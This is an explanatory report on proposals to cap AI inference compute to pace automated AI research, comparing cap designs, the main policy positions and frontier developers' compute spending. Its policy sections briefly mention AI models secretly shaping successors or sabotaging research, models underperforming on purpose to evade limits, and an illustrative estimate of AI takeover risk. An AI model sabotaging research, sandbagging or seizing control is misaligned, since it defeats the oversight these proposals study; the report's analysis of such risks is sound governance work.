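# Commercial demand for AI inference as a cost of, and an obstacle to, inference caps

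## What an inference cap would limit

An inference cap is a legal or agreed limit on how much computing may go into running AI models. Inference means running an existing model, as when chips in a data centre apply it to a user's question and produce an answer. Some proposals for slowing AI research would limit inference because AI systems now do part of that research through inference. Commercial demand complicates this because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sell inference to businesses and the public, using the same kinds of chips as their own research and often the same models. A cap on all inference would take service away from customers, but exempting customers would leave developers with a large amount of working capacity that they might later use for research.

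### Training, inference and the four uses of a chip

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters, which are set during training. For weeks or months, chips repeatedly run the model on huge quantities of data, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjust the parameters. Inference leaves the parameters unchanged. The chips process an input and generate the reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Training and inference are both measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and the speed of a chip or system is measured in FLOP per second. People in the field call computing capacity in general "compute".

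A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, puts its chips to four uses:

- It serves customers, paying or free, through apps and through connections to other firms' software. This is commercial inference.
- It carries out the training runs that produce the models it means to release.
- It runs experiments, mostly smaller training jobs and tests, to find out which ideas deserve a full-scale run.
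- It runs models for itself. This internal inference includes agents that write code or do research, and models that generate data for training other models.

The large training runs that public debate tends to focus on are a small part of the compute AI companies use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models accounted for about a tenth of the company's spending on research compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

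Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. The attempts are inference, so this kind of training involves a great deal of it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), therefore separates inference at deployment from inference during training. A cap needs to make the same distinction. Below, "research compute" means training runs, experiments and internal inference combined, and internal inference includes the attempts made in reinforcement learning.

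### Why anyone would cap inference

Many earlier proposals counted only training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Models that reason at length before answering get part of their ability from compute used when they run, which such a threshold does not count.

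The main argument for capping inference concerns automated AI research. If AI systems could do everything that human AI researchers do, the number of them at work would depend on how much inference compute a developer gave them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to train a frontier model of that time could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second, and that the number of copies would reach many millions within a few years. These automated researchers would look for better software, such as more efficient training methods. Better software would let the same chips run more researchers, or more capable ones, which would find the next improvement sooner. This loop needs no new chips, so limits on chip supply would not stop it, and progress could outrun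 safeguards built for a slower pace. A cap on inference would directly limit the number of automated researchers.

Researchers dispute whether this would happen. Improvements get harder to find, and a toy model from Forethought shows that the outcome depends on how quickly they do. In the model, one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and then about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. The threshold is a factor of two. Forethought thinks the real factor is probably lower, but it relies on an estimate for image recognition whose uncertainty range covers both outcomes. The need to run experiments might also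 slow progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models compute purely as the inference that runs automated researchers, but it acknowledges that compute for experiments could be the bottleneck, in which case an inference cap would restrict progress less than its designers hoped. Measurements have not settled the matter. IFP, a policy think tank, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's own benchmarking showed a faster trend with its recent models, while independent benchmarking by Epoch AI, a research group, showed no recent speed-up.

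### Five designs and one invented fleet

Proposals that restrict inference directly or affect it indirectly differ in what they count. The table applies one example of each design to a hypothetical developer with 100 units of compute. Customer inference uses 35 units, and research uses the other 65: 15 for training runs, 25 for experiments and 25 for internal inference. Customer and internal inference together use 60 units.

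| Design | Example rule | Effect on the 35 customer units | Effect on the 65 research units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on all inference | At most 30 units of inference in total | Fall to somewhere between 5 and 30, as the developer chooses | Internal inference falls to somewhere between 0 and 25; training and experiments escape |
| Rate limit per system | No single AI system may use more than 5 units at once | None, if each customer's session counts as a separate system | A linked group of agents on 25 units must shrink or split up; training and experiments escape |
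| Limit on research compute | At most 30 units for research | None; may grow | Fall to 30 |
| External-inference floor | At least 70% of compute in use must serve outside customers | Must grow to 70 if the whole fleet is to stay in use | Fall to 30, or to 15 if customer use stays at 35 |
| Tax | A surcharge on every token sold | All 35 pay | None pay |

A limit on all inference is the easiest to state. The regulator can cap the number of operations over a period or the number of chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers could respond to a cap on operations by getting more out of each one, and to a cap on chips by running them for longer. It judged that compute caps of either kind would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically on their own. A broad limit can also be reserved for emergencies. MINT Research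 (2026) describes a US proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security throttle a provider's inference after a serious incident.

The problem with a cap on total inference is that the developer decides what to cut. Under a cap of 30 units, the hypothetical developer could stop all its research agents and keep most of its customers, or keep every agent and serve almost no customers. It could also move the 30 idle units to training runs and experiments, which the cap does not cover. To be certain that research agents use no more than 10 units, a regulator would have to set the total at 10, because the developer could cut off every customer first. Customers would then have at most 10 units, and only if the agents used none.

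A rate limit per system would instead restrict how much computation is concentrated in one system. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes an initial limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The chips that Denain and Wu use in their cost estimates have a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the limit equals roughly 100,000 of them at full speed. Ordinary customers would not notice it, because no one person's conversation could need that much. The effect on research depends on how a system is defined. If ten thousand agents that share their findings count as one system, the limit can restrict them, but if each agent counts separately, a developer can run as many as its chips will hold.

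A limit on research compute restricts the activity that worries its supporters. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate ceiling on single training runs as a backstop against evasion. Customers lose nothing under such a rule and may gain, since the developer can sell the compute it may no longer use for research. However, someone must classify every job on every chip as research or non-research.

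An external-inference floor has a similar effect, but works by setting a minimum share of compute for outside use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives 70% as an example and would add a minimum of 25% for safety research with published results, which leaves 5% for everything else. A 100% floor would amount to a pause on frontier development, and any compute without outside users would sit idle.

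That last provision matters below 100% too, because it ties the research allowance to demand. If the floor applies to compute in use, and the invented developer's customers want only 35 units, those 35 must be at least 70% of the compute in use. The developer can then use no more than 50 units in total, which leaves 15 for research and 50 idle. To get the full 30 units of research, it must find customers for another 35, perhaps by cutting prices.

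Because a floor is also a percentage of a lab's compute, the research it allows grows with the lab's fleet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of a lab under such rules, assumes compute that doubles every six months. At that rate, and with customer use growing in step, a 30% research share would pass the original 65 units in less than seven months, whereas an absolute limit of 30 units would not change. By the same arithmetic, a lab in Gan's model that starts a year late can repeat its full-speed research path with an eighth of its compute, where it would have needed half at the outset. A floor or any other percentage rule therefore delays research more than it limits it, unless the regulator keeps raising the percentage.

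A tax sets a price and lets the developer choose the quantity, and its effect depends on where it is collected. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, argue for a surcharge on inference at the point of sale. They are concerned about lost tax revenue and living standards as AI replaces paid work, and taxing sold use makes sense for that purpose. But the surcharge would not apply to internal research, because a developer that runs agents for itself sells nothing. In the invented fleet, it would apply to the 35 units sold but not the 65 used internally, and might make research the more attractive use of a chip. The Forum post's tax on research compute would do the reverse, and its author would reserve a tax on deployment for addressing mass unemployment.

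### The same work for two purposes

A bank's programmer might ask a model to find a bug in a payments program, and a research agent might ask the same model to find a bug in training code. In both cases the chips hold the same parameters, process text and produce tokens, and the arithmetic is nearly identical. The two jobs differ in who sent the request and how the answer is used.

Gan cites earlier work arguing that compute can be separated into training and inference. That separation would help a regulator find an undeclared training run, but it would not distinguish the bank's programmer from the research agent, because both use inference. Knowing who sent the request does not fully solve the problem either. AI Futures Project notes that an outside company could buy inference, nominally for commercial use, then use it to generate training data or reinforcement-learning attempts and send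 the results back to the developer. The group therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, with auditors inside the companies to check.

A regulator thus has to limit both kinds of inference or find a way to tell them apart. In the invented fleet, a regulator who could measure only the arithmetic would find 60 units of inference, and could not limit the 25 that serve research without risking limits on the other 35. To spare the 35, the regulator would also need evidence of who made each request and where the output went.

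## The main positions on commercial inference

People who write about slowing AI disagree on whether customers deserve protection from inference caps and how far a government should go to provide it. Some see no good reason to limit inference at all. Others would limit research but not customers' use, or require developers to serve more customers. Anthony Aguirre would limit the size of any AI system, regardless of its use. Two other proposals would not limit compute. One would restrict which models may do AI research, and the other would restrict how much danger a company may create.

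Much of this writing responds to a July 2026 open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" automated AI research. The letter did not specify what pacing would involve, and several groups have since tried to do so.

### The case for leaving inference uncapped

Customers use AI inference to get answers and code they want. A cap would immediately deprive them of some of this output, and if the cap also slowed the next generation of models, they would lose more later. The Institute for Progress (IFP) says the benefits of more advanced AI could include faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases.

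The danger on the other side is much harder to measure. IFP examined the claims behind the open letter and found empirical support for one, that companies are getting closer to automating AI research. The claims that this would be dangerous, and that slowing down is a good response, rest more on qualitative argument, though IFP could not rule them out. Even full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their present rate. Training data could run short, or the skills models learn in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, might not carry over to messier work.

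Slowing down could also add risks. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, separates the danger that comes with each gain in capability from the danger that accumulates every month a model is in use. If research slows, the same gains take more months, so the monthly danger has longer to build up. Gan also cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026), who show that faster technological development can lower total risk when standing still is not safe, and the economist Joshua Gans (2025), who finds that learning from a technology's adoption generally favours adopting it faster. Both results concern technology in general and do not imply a position on inference caps. Gan's own model does not favour speed either, since slower research also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability.

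Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, explains how a short pause can backfire. While a ban on large training runs holds, chips keep improving and researchers keep finding better methods. When the ban ends, developers can use this accumulated progress, which Calero calls an overhang, all at once, and capabilities climb faster than they would have without the pause. If dangerous capabilities arrive during that rapid climb, society has less time to deal with them than if nobody had paused.

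A country that slows down alone may also lose its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate around six months. A government with the power to limit computing may use it for other purposes. Calero reports the worry that this would be like "handing the government a hammer", and Aguirre concedes that his own plan, within a single country, would look a lot like nationalising computation.

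IFP and Calero both leave open the possibility that governments should slow AI at some point. IFP does not think that automated research justifies a slowdown at present, but it wants thresholds and plans ready in case that changes. Calero is unsure whether a slowdown is desirable now or ever will be. Uncertainty about the danger is a good reason to hold off on a slowdown for now, but it is a much weaker reason to put off preparing for one.

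The case is also stronger against some designs than others. A cap on all inference would take away benefits people already have in order to prevent a danger that comes from a different use of the same chips. A limit on research alone would leave today's services in place and put only future improvements at risk, which is why many people who take the danger seriously prefer it.

### Limiting research and protecting customers

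AI Futures Project published the most detailed plan of this kind in August 2026, after spending about a week on it, and called it tentative. The plan would begin aggressive pacing at roughly the point the group calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. The group's members have median estimates for when this will happen that range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing today would do good or make little difference, but all favour trying out a moderate version now.

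The plan starts with a 100 percent floor for customer use as a stopgap, which the group thinks the government could impose with little preparation. The stopgap's weaknesses are that companies might generate and store training data beforehand, and that human researchers could go on making inference more efficient. If catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away, the group would skip this stage.

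The next stage replaces it with the shares described earlier, about 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. The remaining 5 percent would have to cover everything that makes models more capable, including training runs, experiments and research agents.

The plan requires publication because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. Companies know far more about their own work than any regulator, and most projects contribute to both. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would bear the whole cost and then hand the results to its competitors. But publication also discourages useful safety work. A company may not want to run safety experiments on its best production code if the code will leak, and experiments on other code may reveal less about the models that matter.

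AI Futures Project suggests starting the safety share at around 5 percent, low enough to tolerate even if companies used all of it for capabilities. The share would rise towards 25 percent once the arrangement was producing more safety progress than capability progress. Auditors could let a company withhold some material, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety organisations.

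To estimate the effect, the group assumed that the shares would begin at Automated Coder and that safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, making the effective capability share 10 percent. Its main reservation about the result is that a constant share adds most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group most wants time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems are good enough to help with safety research. For example, suppose one stage of progress would take six months at full speed and a later, faster stage would take one month. Slowing both to a third of their speed adds twelve months to the early stage and only two to the later one.

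Gan's model, which he calibrated to the group's example, can be used to estimate roughly how much research would slow. His lab begins with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers. The pace of research varies with the square root of the compute used for it. If the capability share fell from 50 percent to 5, research at a given date and level of capability would run at √(5/50), or about 32 percent of its former pace. With an effective share of 10 percent, it would run at about 45 percent. The square root is an assumption, and a different exponent would change these figures, but under any such rule with diminishing returns, cutting research compute by 90 percent would slow progress by less than 90 percent.

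The group would have the government measure capabilities directly and adjust the shares in response. Companies might deliberately make their models underperform to avoid tighter limits, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this. It expects domestic pacing to gain at most a year or so, because Chinese developers would be catching up. An international agreement might gain years or decades.

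The Institute for Progress also wants to move resources from research to use, but only after a warning sign. Under its proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would work with companies to specify which automated research activities carry severe risks and at what threshold. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider ways to encourage it to move compute and staff to other work. This could be serving existing models, building applications such as the protein-structure system AlphaFold, making models safer, or making society better able to withstand attacks.

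Fist and Khan, who co-wrote the report, argue in a shorter essay that this need not slow innovation overall, because the resources would support invention in other fields. IFP even expects that AI capabilities might improve much faster under its form of pacing than they do today. Thresholds also have a political appeal, because people who doubt that automated research will ever become dangerous can agree to a rule that takes effect only if it does. But IFP leaves it to the future guidelines to set a numerical threshold and to decide how strong the incentives to move resources would have to be.

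Calero proposes a cap and a tax instead of AI Futures Project's floor, each for a different kind of harm. The hard cap on a company's yearly research compute addresses harms that could arrive suddenly, such as loss of control over a model. The progressive tax below the cap addresses harms that grow more smoothly as capabilities improve. The tax starts only above a certain amount of compute, so small firms are exempt, and the most valuable research continues because companies will pay the tax to do it. A company could earn a higher cap with an approved safety case, a documented argument that it can manage faster progress.

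Calero would count a job as research if the company controls the compute or pays for the model access, and the output benefits its research in some way. Customer inference falls outside that definition. He acknowledges that caps on individual companies hold back the leaders while followers catch up, and that having more companies at the frontier makes some risks worse.

His protection of customers has a limit, because he keeps a tax on deployment as a fallback against mass unemployment. The tax would rise with the capability of the model. He prefers this to a flat tax on tokens, which would fall equally on weaker systems that mostly help workers do their jobs. The tax depends on evidence that more capable models replace more workers. It also could not be very high, because businesses would switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

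AI Futures Project's plan would require a developer to serve customers, IFP's would encourage it, and Calero's would leave the choice to the developer. But all three plans need someone to decide which jobs are research.

### Limiting large-scale inference whoever uses it

Aguirre's proposal in *Keep the Future Human* avoids that decision because it limits a system's scale regardless of its purpose. Existing law offers little precedent for it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, lists existing rules based on compute thresholds and finds that all of them attach duties to training and none to inference.

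Aguirre wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, which he believes nobody could control. He proposes two limits that governments would adjust over time. The total computation behind any AI model's output could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, more than had gone into any model when he wrote in 2025. No system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 chips at full speed. At that rate, a system would perform 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days. Developers would have to report anything above a hundredth of either limit. For the inference rate, Aguirre equates the reporting level to about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

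He chose hard numbers because governments that distrust each other need a rule they can check. Compute is measurable, and the chips come from very few manufacturers. Many chips already contain security features that could help with enforcement. A chip could carry a fixed list of the other chips it may connect to, which would cap the size of a cluster. It could also require a new licence after a set amount of inference, so a regulator could stop a model by withholding the next licence. The regulator would see measurements of chip activity without seeing the models or the data, which matters to businesses that send confidential material to AI services.

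Aguirre describes a system as connected neural networks and other software, which suggests that a large group of linked research agents would count as a single system. Few customers would come near the limit, but the rule does not exempt them. A bank that linked its agents together on more than 100,000 chips would break the limit, just as a developer's research division would.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a reason to focus on the largest users. If a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of inference, running it that way may require a large cluster, which governments could already be monitoring. The argument fails if better software makes the same ability possible on smaller clusters.

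Aguirre recognises the problem. He cites a study that found that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate applied to the most capable models, the same performance would take about one-sixteenth of the compute after three years. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, bringing it closer to ordinary commercial use each time. Aguirre also doubts that compute limits would prevent highly disruptive AI unless governments set them quite low, so he would make developers strictly liable, without proof of negligence, for harm from systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous.

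The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much stricter about training and, at first sight, more generous about use. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for those above 10²², and ban further training of older models above 10²³. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. People could still run existing models. Scher and colleagues accept in their commentary that AI chips have legitimate uses, such as running the present versions of ChatGPT, and they set no limit on how many customers a company may serve.

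That permission comes with conditions. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. To help inspectors distinguish inference from training, the treaty's technical body could limit the chips' speed, the connections between them or their numerical precision. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The treaty's governing council could also limit chip production to replacements and a modest expansion. Customers would keep the models they had but miss most of the improvements that further research would have brought, and the stock of chips running those models might hardly grow.

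For Scher and colleagues, the whole approach depends on stopping training before anyone creates a model that can substantially automate AI development or cause catastrophic harm simply by running. If such a model already exists, they write, governments must control inference as well as training, and by more invasive means. Such a model may exist soon. According to the Institute for Progress, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. A treaty that took effect after that could not leave customer inference as free as the present draft does.

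### Restricting the model or the risk

AI Futures Project describes two further options that do not set compute shares. Under one, a company could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Customers could use the newest model as soon as the company released it.

Fist and Khan observe that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Under the age rule, the public could instead get each model before the company's own researchers were allowed to work with it, which would give society more time to respond. The rule would also delay the point when a model could sabotage research or secretly shape its successor to share its aims.

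The age rule restricts a company more when models improve faster, because a nine-month-old model is then further behind a new one. If progress is slow, the old model is nearly as good and the company loses little, so someone who doubts that automated research will cause an acceleration can accept the rule without expecting it to do much harm. Modelling by the group suggests that the age rule would allow faster progress than the group's compute shares would while models are weaker, and slower progress once they are stronger, which is closer to the pattern the group wants. It recommends that the government adopt either the shares or the age rule, but not both.

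However, the rule does not limit quantity, so a company could run as many nine-month-old research agents as its chips could support, and could divert chips from serving customers to do it. Auditors would also have to judge whether each use of a newer model counted as AI research. The group would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would give them up if companies exploited them.

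The other option is to limit risk directly, which the group considers best if a government could do it well. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would combine their estimates and require the company to keep the risk below a ceiling, such as 1 percent a month.

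That figure comes from an illustration. The group supposes that going from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It thinks regulation might reduce the chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, it arrives at roughly 1 percent per company per month. At that rate, if the companies' risks are independent, the combined chance of catastrophe reaches 40 percent after about 17 months and about 60 percent after 30 months. Since the regime is meant to make the transition last longer, a regulator aiming for 40 percent would need a monthly average below 1 percent per company. AI Futures Project calls the level enormously high and contrasts it with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic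 failure per flight hour.

Under a risk ceiling, a company could gain room by taking precautions that don't count toward a compute share, such as adopting a less efficient but safer training method or withdrawing a model that its staff had caught misbehaving. The ceiling would not protect customers as such. If assessors judged that the danger came from a model in public use, the company might have to restrict that use, even though it would have fully complied with a floor.

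The weakness is that estimating risk requires judgement. Companies would press assessors for favourable estimates, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. It is easier to check whether a company kept 70 percent of its compute for customers than whether its risk was 0.9 or 1.1 percent.

### Where the positions part

The effect of a 70 percent floor on a company depends largely on how much of its compute already serves customers. A company whose customers used two-thirds of its chips would have to change little. But Gan interprets one frontier lab's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A company in that position might have to more than double the share of compute that customers receive, and would need to find people willing to use the added capacity.

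The positions also rest on different views of what customers would lose. Opponents of a cap focus first on the services that customers would lose immediately. Gan points out that limiting research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for any compute that a developer could give them after finishing its research. A plan that preserves today's services may still leave customers worse off in two years than they would have been without it, and its supporters have to show that the reduction in risk justifies that loss.

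Resistance to inference caps may not be proportional to their commercial cost. The AI Futures Project designed its floor so that developers could keep earning revenue, and the Institute for Progress wants any reallocation to keep them commercially viable. Aguirre expects industry to oppose any binding regulation, and says companies tend to support reasonable rules in general but fight each specific one. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

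The disagreement over how to separate customer use from other uses is partly about whether auditors could do it reliably. AI Futures Project believes that people working inside the companies could learn to recognise AI research after some trial and error. Calero is more cautious about cases such as synthetic data, or a developer's use of its own models for its finances. If auditors cannot make the distinction reliably, a limit like Aguirre's, which does not require it, becomes more attractive despite its bluntness.

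Finally, protecting customers leaves capacity in place that developers could redirect to research once the rule lapses. AI Futures Project calls compute that an agreement keeps out of capability research "dry tinder", and fears that it could produce a very fast acceleration when the agreement ends. The group is less concerned about this under domestic rules, which it expects to be short-lived. Under an agreement meant to last decades, this commercial capacity could grow throughout.

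## How much AI compute serves customers

Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44 percent a year earlier. These figures come from the company's accounts, which are the clearest public evidence from any frontier developer. They are evidence against the argument that an inference cap would fall mainly on the public because serving customers already takes most of the money spent on AI compute, and a growing share of it.

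People who make or dispute the claim often have different quantities in mind, any one of which can rise while the others fall. The first is inference's share of all AI computing, which covers every company and every purpose, including internal inference. The second is commercial inference's share of one developer's compute, which excludes internal inference and is the share a customer floor would regulate. The third is frontier developers' share of the world's AI chips, which determines how much of the world's capacity a rule for those companies would cover, whatever they use it for.

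### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes the offering as the largest of its kind in history. US rules required the company to publish its accounts first, in a prospectus called an S-1. The table uses the breakdown of that filing from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the last row combines free and paying users.

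| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filing |
| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filing |
| Free use, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
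| Paying customers' share, at most | 44% | 27% | Tom's Hardware's calculation |
| Paying and free users' share, at most | 49% | 34% | Arithmetic from the rows above |

*Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, in the Hindustan Times, gives the same totals for the two half-years, but the split between uses depends on Tom's Hardware's reading.

The customer shares are upper limits because cost of revenue, the accounting line for the cost of delivering a product, can include expenses other than compute. The chips that served paying customers may therefore have cost less than the full $2.38 billion. Free use is harder to measure because Anthropic also records compute costs under research and under sales and marketing. Tom's Hardware allowed up to $640 million for free use, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for Anthropic's own work. Gan's figure of 73 percent for uses other than paying customers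 matches this table, but it groups free users with research. If free users count as customers, as most people would assume, Anthropic's own work took at least 66 percent.

Anthropic's spending on compute for paying customers grew about 2.3 times over the year, while its spending on compute for research and internal use grew about five times. Of the $6.6 billion it added to its half-yearly compute bill, roughly 21 percent went to serving paying customers and 71 percent to research and internal use.

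A share of spending also doesn't reflect changes in how much output each dollar of serving buys. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold while the cost of serving those customers little more than doubled. Higher prices or a richer mix of products could explain part of that gap, but efficiency matters too. In September 2026 Anthropic said its new Opus 5.5 model cost about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, which it attributed to both a lower price and better efficiency. Customers can therefore receive much more output while the share of compute spending that goes to serving them falls.

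The 27 percent also does not measure how much customers wanted. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* quotes the company as saying that "customer demand exceeds available compute". Anthropic decides how to divide this scarce supply and does not disclose how it chooses. A company with unmet demand could raise the share of its compute that serves customers more easily than one that had to find more users, but the filing does not establish how much more Anthropic's customers would buy, or at what price.

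The third quarter may have looked different. Anthropic amended its prospectus on 2 November, and *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, puts compute and infrastructure spending for July to September at $9.86 billion, more than in the whole first half. Neither Sacra nor the press accounts of the amendment say how much of that sum went to serving customers and how much to research. They do report that $5 billion of it paid for short-term capacity. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), this capacity cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts.

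Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds what it has contracted for, but it manages its chips as a single pool, so the reason for a purchase is not evidence of which jobs ran on it. If all $5 billion had gone to paying customers, they would have accounted for about half of the quarter's compute spending. If their share had stayed at 27 percent, they would have accounted for about $2.6 billion. Paying customers would have needed about 71 percent of the third quarter's spending to reach half of the total for the first nine months. That would have been an abrupt reversal, but a smaller rise is quite possible, and the trend up to June is not good evidence of the share in September.

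### OpenAI and two smaller developers

A separate estimate for Anthropic's full year 2025 falls between the table's two half-year figures. Epoch AI compiled it before the prospectus appeared, using press reports of the company's projections. Those reports gave revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 percent, which implies that serving customers cost $2.7 billion. They also gave $4.1 billion for training, which Epoch AI treats as research compute. Serving customers therefore accounted for 40 percent of the combined $6.8 billion. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative because it could not tell exactly which accounting definitions the reported figures were based on.

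Epoch AI made the same comparison for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $38 million on inference and $142 million on research compute, so inference was 21 percent of the combined spending. Z.ai spent $9 million on inference and $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025, so its inference share was 5 percent.

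Those low shares probably reflect the companies' stage of growth. Each company's revenue was well under half of its spending on research compute, and a developer has to pay for training before it has a model to sell. But Anthropic's share fell while its revenue was growing very fast, so more sales do not necessarily increase the share that serves customers, which also depends on how quickly the developer expands its research.

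OpenAI matters more than either of the smaller companies, but much less is known about how it splits its compute. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. About 81 percent of its cost of revenue and close to half of its total costs went to Microsoft.

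Those percentages break down the spending by recipient, not by how the chips were used. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, and a company can use rented chips to serve customers, do research, or alternate between the two. Press reports put OpenAI's total cloud bill for 2025 at about $16 billion, but that figure also combines all uses.

Anthropic's ratio is a poor substitute for the missing OpenAI figure because OpenAI has a far larger consumer business. More than 1 billion people were using ChatGPT each week by August 2026, according to Sacra. Many of them pay nothing, and if OpenAI records some of the cost of serving them outside cost of revenue, even a complete figure for that line would understate commercial inference. The reported accounts don't show whether customers use a minority or a majority of OpenAI's compute.

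### From dollars to chips

These figures are in dollars, whereas an inference cap would be measured in chips or operations, and the two kinds of measure can give considerably different results. In 2025 Anthropic's reported cloud bill was 42 percent of OpenAI's, but according to an OpenAI memo to investors, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of that year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9.

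Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests several reasons for the gap. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity too late in the year to affect the annual bill much. It uses many chips designed by Amazon and Google, which may cost less to rent than the Nvidia chips that OpenAI mostly uses and may do less computing per watt. The two sources may define compute spending differently. And OpenAI was estimating a competitor's capacity, so Epoch AI gives that estimate a wide margin of error.

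Price differences within one company can also make the customer share of spending differ from the customer share of chips. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on compute, of which $27 million serves customers. If all the customer work ran on short-term capacity at one and a half times the usual price, it would occupy only about 20 percent of the chips. If research used the expensive capacity instead, customer work would occupy about 36 percent. Neither figure is close to a majority. But for a company near a legal threshold, a difference this large could determine whether it complied.

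Customers' share of operations could be lower than their share of chip time. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100 equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. Chips rarely run at their peak, so this unit doesn't measure the operations they perform. While a model generates a reply, a chip often spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, so it may perform fewer operations in an hour than it would in a training run.

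A larger error comes from confusing what customers pay with what it costs to serve them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion from customers and spent $2.38 billion on serving them. "Spending on inference" could describe either amount, though the first is nearly seven times the second. Anyone who compared customers' payments with Anthropic's research spending would conclude that inference dominated, even though most of the compute spending went to research.

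Cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services, and the developer's compute bill doesn't always include this inference. Before 2026, OpenAI received 20 percent of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and did not pay for the chips, so its compute bill largely left this inference out. Anthropic pays for the chips, records the whole sale as its own revenue and then gives the cloud provider a share. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) confirms that Anthropic's prospectus records these sales at their full value.

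Counting the chips that other companies use to host a developer's models can change whether customers appear to use most of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models amounted to up to about 25 percent of OpenAI's own fleet. If customers used 40 of every 100 chips that OpenAI rented for itself (an invented figure), adding the full 25 for Microsoft's customers would raise their share to 65 of 125, or 52 percent.

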